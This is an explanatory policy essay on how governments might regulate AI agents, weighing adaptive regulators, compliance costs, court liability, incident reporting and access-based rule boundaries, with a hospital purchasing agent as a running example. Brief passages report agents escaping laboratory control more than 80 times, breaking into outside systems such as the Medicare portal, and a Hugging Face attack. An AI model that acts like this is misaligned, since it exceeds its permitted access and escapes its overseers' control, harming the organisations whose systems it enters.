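AI developers release new models faster than legislators can write rules, so a law might regulate a technology that companies no longer use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants safeguards that change as AI passes successive levels of capability, and accepts that interpreting them will take judgement, according to Giella.

Microsoft proposes that Congress decide in advance, by law, what a regulator may do, from demanding information and testing up to restricting a company's computing power. The regulator could then respond to a new model without waiting for a new law.

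But broad powers make the rules less predictable, and officials could use them badly. Congress could limit this risk by requiring the regulator to publish its reasons and by having the stronger powers expire after a few years unless renewed. Limits on what a hospital's agent can access need less flexibility, because they don't depend on the model.

### Unwritten rules in Washington

In November 2026 President Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg, although he also said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. His administration has nevertheless informally insisted that laboratories delay products or do more testing. Giella reports that in December Smith praised these interventions.

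He had been less pleased in July, when he complained that "without rules, businesses can't plan" in an interview described in The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Brad Smith* (2026). The two views are compatible, because someone can support one delay and still want to know what would trigger the next.

The largest American developers therefore already face something close to compulsion. Their practical choice is between written and unwritten rules, and a company that opposes legislation to avoid government control may not avoid it. Hospitals and other deployers are in a different position because the White House isn't asking them to delay anything.

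### What compliance would cost

Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a patchwork of laws would be "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". He thinks a federal law could benefit both consumers and industry, but only if it overrides state laws. The coalition that wrote to the Senate instead wants a federal minimum that states can exceed.

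The cost of a patchwork of state laws depends on whether they conflict. If one state allows 15 days to report an incident and another allows 72 hours, a developer can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. Different definitions of an incident are more expensive, because lawyers must analyse each event under each definition. But differences between states can also be useful to researchers, who could estimate the effect of breach notification laws only because states adopted them at different times.

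Compliance is also harder on small companies. If preparing for an audit takes 500 hours at £50 an hour, it costs £25,000. That is 2.5% of revenue for a company with sales of £1 million, and 0.0025% for one with sales of £1 billion.

Some of the best evidence on the effects of binding rules comes from the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that the law had led about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear, and that the arrival of new apps fell by half. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors a week after enforcement began. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became more concentrated. The changes in supplier use and concentration had mostly faded by the end of 2018, except among advertising suppliers.

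These studies show that a binding rule can remove products and favour large companies, at least for a time. They don't show how many of the lost apps were useful or how many had handled data badly. A short list of limits on an agent's access should cost less to comply with than the GDPR, which is much broader. The cost would depend heavily on suppliers. If purchasing agents came with restricted accounts by default, a small clinic would have little to do to comply.

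Critics suspect that large companies understand this advantage. In *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, Endicott (2026) writes that Microsoft's campaign looks like "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". But Constantin reports that Microsoft would limit government testing to the "true frontier" and exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, partly to spare smaller developers rules they couldn't meet. Smith has also suggested that the most powerful computing might one day belong in a national laboratory instead of at Microsoft or its competitors, which would not help Microsoft protect its lead.

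The exemption for downloaded models leaves a gap, because an agent running on one can delete the same database as an agent running on a model that the government has tested. Exempting small deployers would create a similar gap, since a small clinic's patient records are as sensitive as a large hospital's.

### The cost of delay

Strict rules could also delay beneficial agents. Reed and colleagues give the example of an AI that diagnoses patients slightly less accurately than the average specialist, but much sooner. Society might reasonably accept it where specialists are scarce. Requiring the AI to match the average specialist's accuracy before it is used would prevent some wrong diagnoses, but would leave other patients waiting.

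The same applies to cyber defence. Microsoft wants wider access to defensive AI tools so organisations can fix their weaknesses before dangerous capabilities spread. If a hospital had to wait six months for its defensive agent to be certified, attackers could exploit the hospital's weaknesses during that time.

A defensive agent often needs broad access, which makes its mistakes more dangerous. Regulators could deal with this by varying the delay according to the action. The agent might be allowed to start looking for suspicious activity and disconnecting individual computers straight away, but need a person's approval to delete files or shut down a whole ward's network.

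There seems to be little direct evidence on whether binding rules would slow the adoption of agents. In McKinsey's survey, the share of smaller organisations scaling agents stayed at 22% over a year when few agent-specific rules applied to them, so something else was holding them back. Rules might even increase adoption by reassuring cautious buyers. Suleyman makes a similar argument, that governance would give society confidence in AI. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured the effect for agents.

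### Liability after harm

A government could leave courts to make companies pay for the harm they cause, instead of telling them what to do. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell argued that this works better than regulation when companies understand their risks better than a regulator would, can pay for the harm, and expect their victims to sue. Liability also saves administrative work, because courts become involved only after something goes wrong.

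| Condition | A large developer | A small deployer |
|---|---|---|
| It understands the risk better than a regulator | Usually | It knows its own network but not the model |
| It can pay for the harm | Yes, except after a catastrophe | Often not |
| Victims will discover the harm and sue | Uncertain | Uncertain, especially if each victim loses little |

The last row is the main problem, because victims can't sue if they never find out they were harmed. Australian officials took about three months to learn that an agent had entered the Medicare portal.

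California's case against OpenAI shows what conduct liability can cover. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November 2026 under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

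If these claims succeed, they will show that general laws not written for AI can apply to an experiment inside a laboratory, which sector regulators mostly can't regulate. The case could also give voluntary promises some legal force, because a company that advertises safeguards it doesn't have may be deceiving the public. Other companies might respond by promising less.

Smalley reports that California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation in its lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each loss of control as one violation, the penalties would total only about $200,000. A court could instead count each misleading statement or each misled customer. The more serious threats to OpenAI are an order to change how it works and the loss of any profits from the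 disputed practices. Bonta seeks both, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

The case also shows how slow liability can be. OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, and California sued 118 days later. That is fairly quick for a complicated lawsuit, but a trial and appeals could take years. A containment rule would have had to work within the four days between the July outage and the return of the agents' message board.

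The lawsuit hasn't made it easy to get information either. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A coalition of 15 states has also demanded transparency from OpenAI about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

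OpenAI replies that it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. It also says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. Being singled out isn't much of a defence if the allegations are true, but it does reflect a weakness of liability. A lawsuit directly binds only the company that a prosecutor or victim chooses to sue, whereas a rule would bind all the laboratories.

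### Reporting and nothing else

A government could require organisations to report serious incidents and leave them free to design their agents as they like. This would be cheap, and the rule would go out of date slowly because it wouldn't mention any particular technology. The reports would also give legislators the evidence they need to decide which other rules are worthwhile. However, the rule wouldn't protect the first victim, because organisations would report an incident only after it had caused harm.

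Organisations may also avoid looking for incidents. Reed and colleagues point out that thorough monitoring produces evidence against the organisation that does it, while one that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance.

For example, suppose the hospital has a 20% chance each year of an incident that would lead to a £50,000 fine. Monitoring its agent costs £5,000 a year and would always detect the incident. If the hospital monitors and reports, it can expect to pay £15,000 a year, including an average of £10,000 in fines. If it doesn't monitor, and outsiders would discover only one incident in ten, it can expect to pay £1,000 a year.

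Suppose the regulator waives the fine for any incident that the hospital reports promptly. Monitoring still costs £5,000, which is more than £1,000. The hospital might monitor anyway to protect its own money, but it has less reason to if the harm falls on patients or suppliers. A reporting law therefore needs at least one design rule: a duty to monitor the agent and keep logs.

The protection for honest reports also needs to apply across regulators. Reed and colleagues describe how a bank that finds bias through monitoring for its financial regulator might also uncover breaches of data protection law and the AI Act. If only one of the three authorities promised leniency, the bank would still have a reason not to look for bias.

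### Only sensitive networks

Another compromise is to bind only the organisations where a failure would be most harmful. This was close to Microsoft's position in 2023, when its *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* proposed "safety brakes" for highly capable models used in critical infrastructure. Hospitals, banks and utilities often have regulators already, and a small design studio would have no new paperwork.

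However, the type of organisation is an imperfect guide to how dangerous its agent is. A hospital's agent might only write the canteen menu, while a marketing company's agent might have the email addresses of every patient at a fertility clinic. Rules for sensitive networks would cover the first agent and could miss the second. They would also do little about an agent that breaks into one of these networks from a laboratory, unless they also bound the laboratory.

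It might be better to base the boundary on what the agent can do. A binding rule could apply to any agent that can move large sums, delete live records, read other people's confidential data, or change another organisation's systems. This would exempt the menu agent but cover the marketing agent. To avoid the rule, some organisations would give their agents less access, which would usually be good.

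Such a boundary would also cover deployers, who often get little attention in the debate. Tom Northrup, founder of Human First AI and a systems architect at Microsoft, told Giella that laws for the largest technology companies won't protect a business unless someone there controls what its AI may do.

### Facts and values

Some of these disagreements would shrink with better evidence, but others would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures.

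| Subject | What evidence could settle | What people could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | How much of the damage falls on them | How much risk a company may impose on them for its own benefit |
| Small companies | How many would leave the market | How much choice is worth giving up for safety |
| State laws | What it costs to follow several of them | Whether states should be free to protect their residents more strictly |
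| Useful agents | How much good a delay would prevent | Whether to accept some harm to one person to help another |

Reed and colleagues propose that an AI should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. This standard is partly a value judgement, because someone has to choose which human to compare it with. British law on self-driving vehicles refers to "careful and competent" drivers, a higher standard than the average driver. The hospital could compare the AI with its best purchasing clerk, its average clerk, or no clerk at all, since it has a vacancy it has been unable to fill.

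People also disagree over who should decide which AI risks private companies may take. Smith thinks governments and societies should. Someone who gives more weight to economic freedom might leave the decision to buyers and sellers when they bear the consequences themselves. Leaving it to them is easier to defend for the glove budget than for patients' records.

People also disagree about what to do while the facts are unknown. Even after 300 test orders without a mistake, some would keep the hospital's agent off the network until it was proven safe, while others would let it run unless someone showed it was dangerous. More testing would narrow the disagreement about errors like ordering the wrong glove size, but not about very rare failures.
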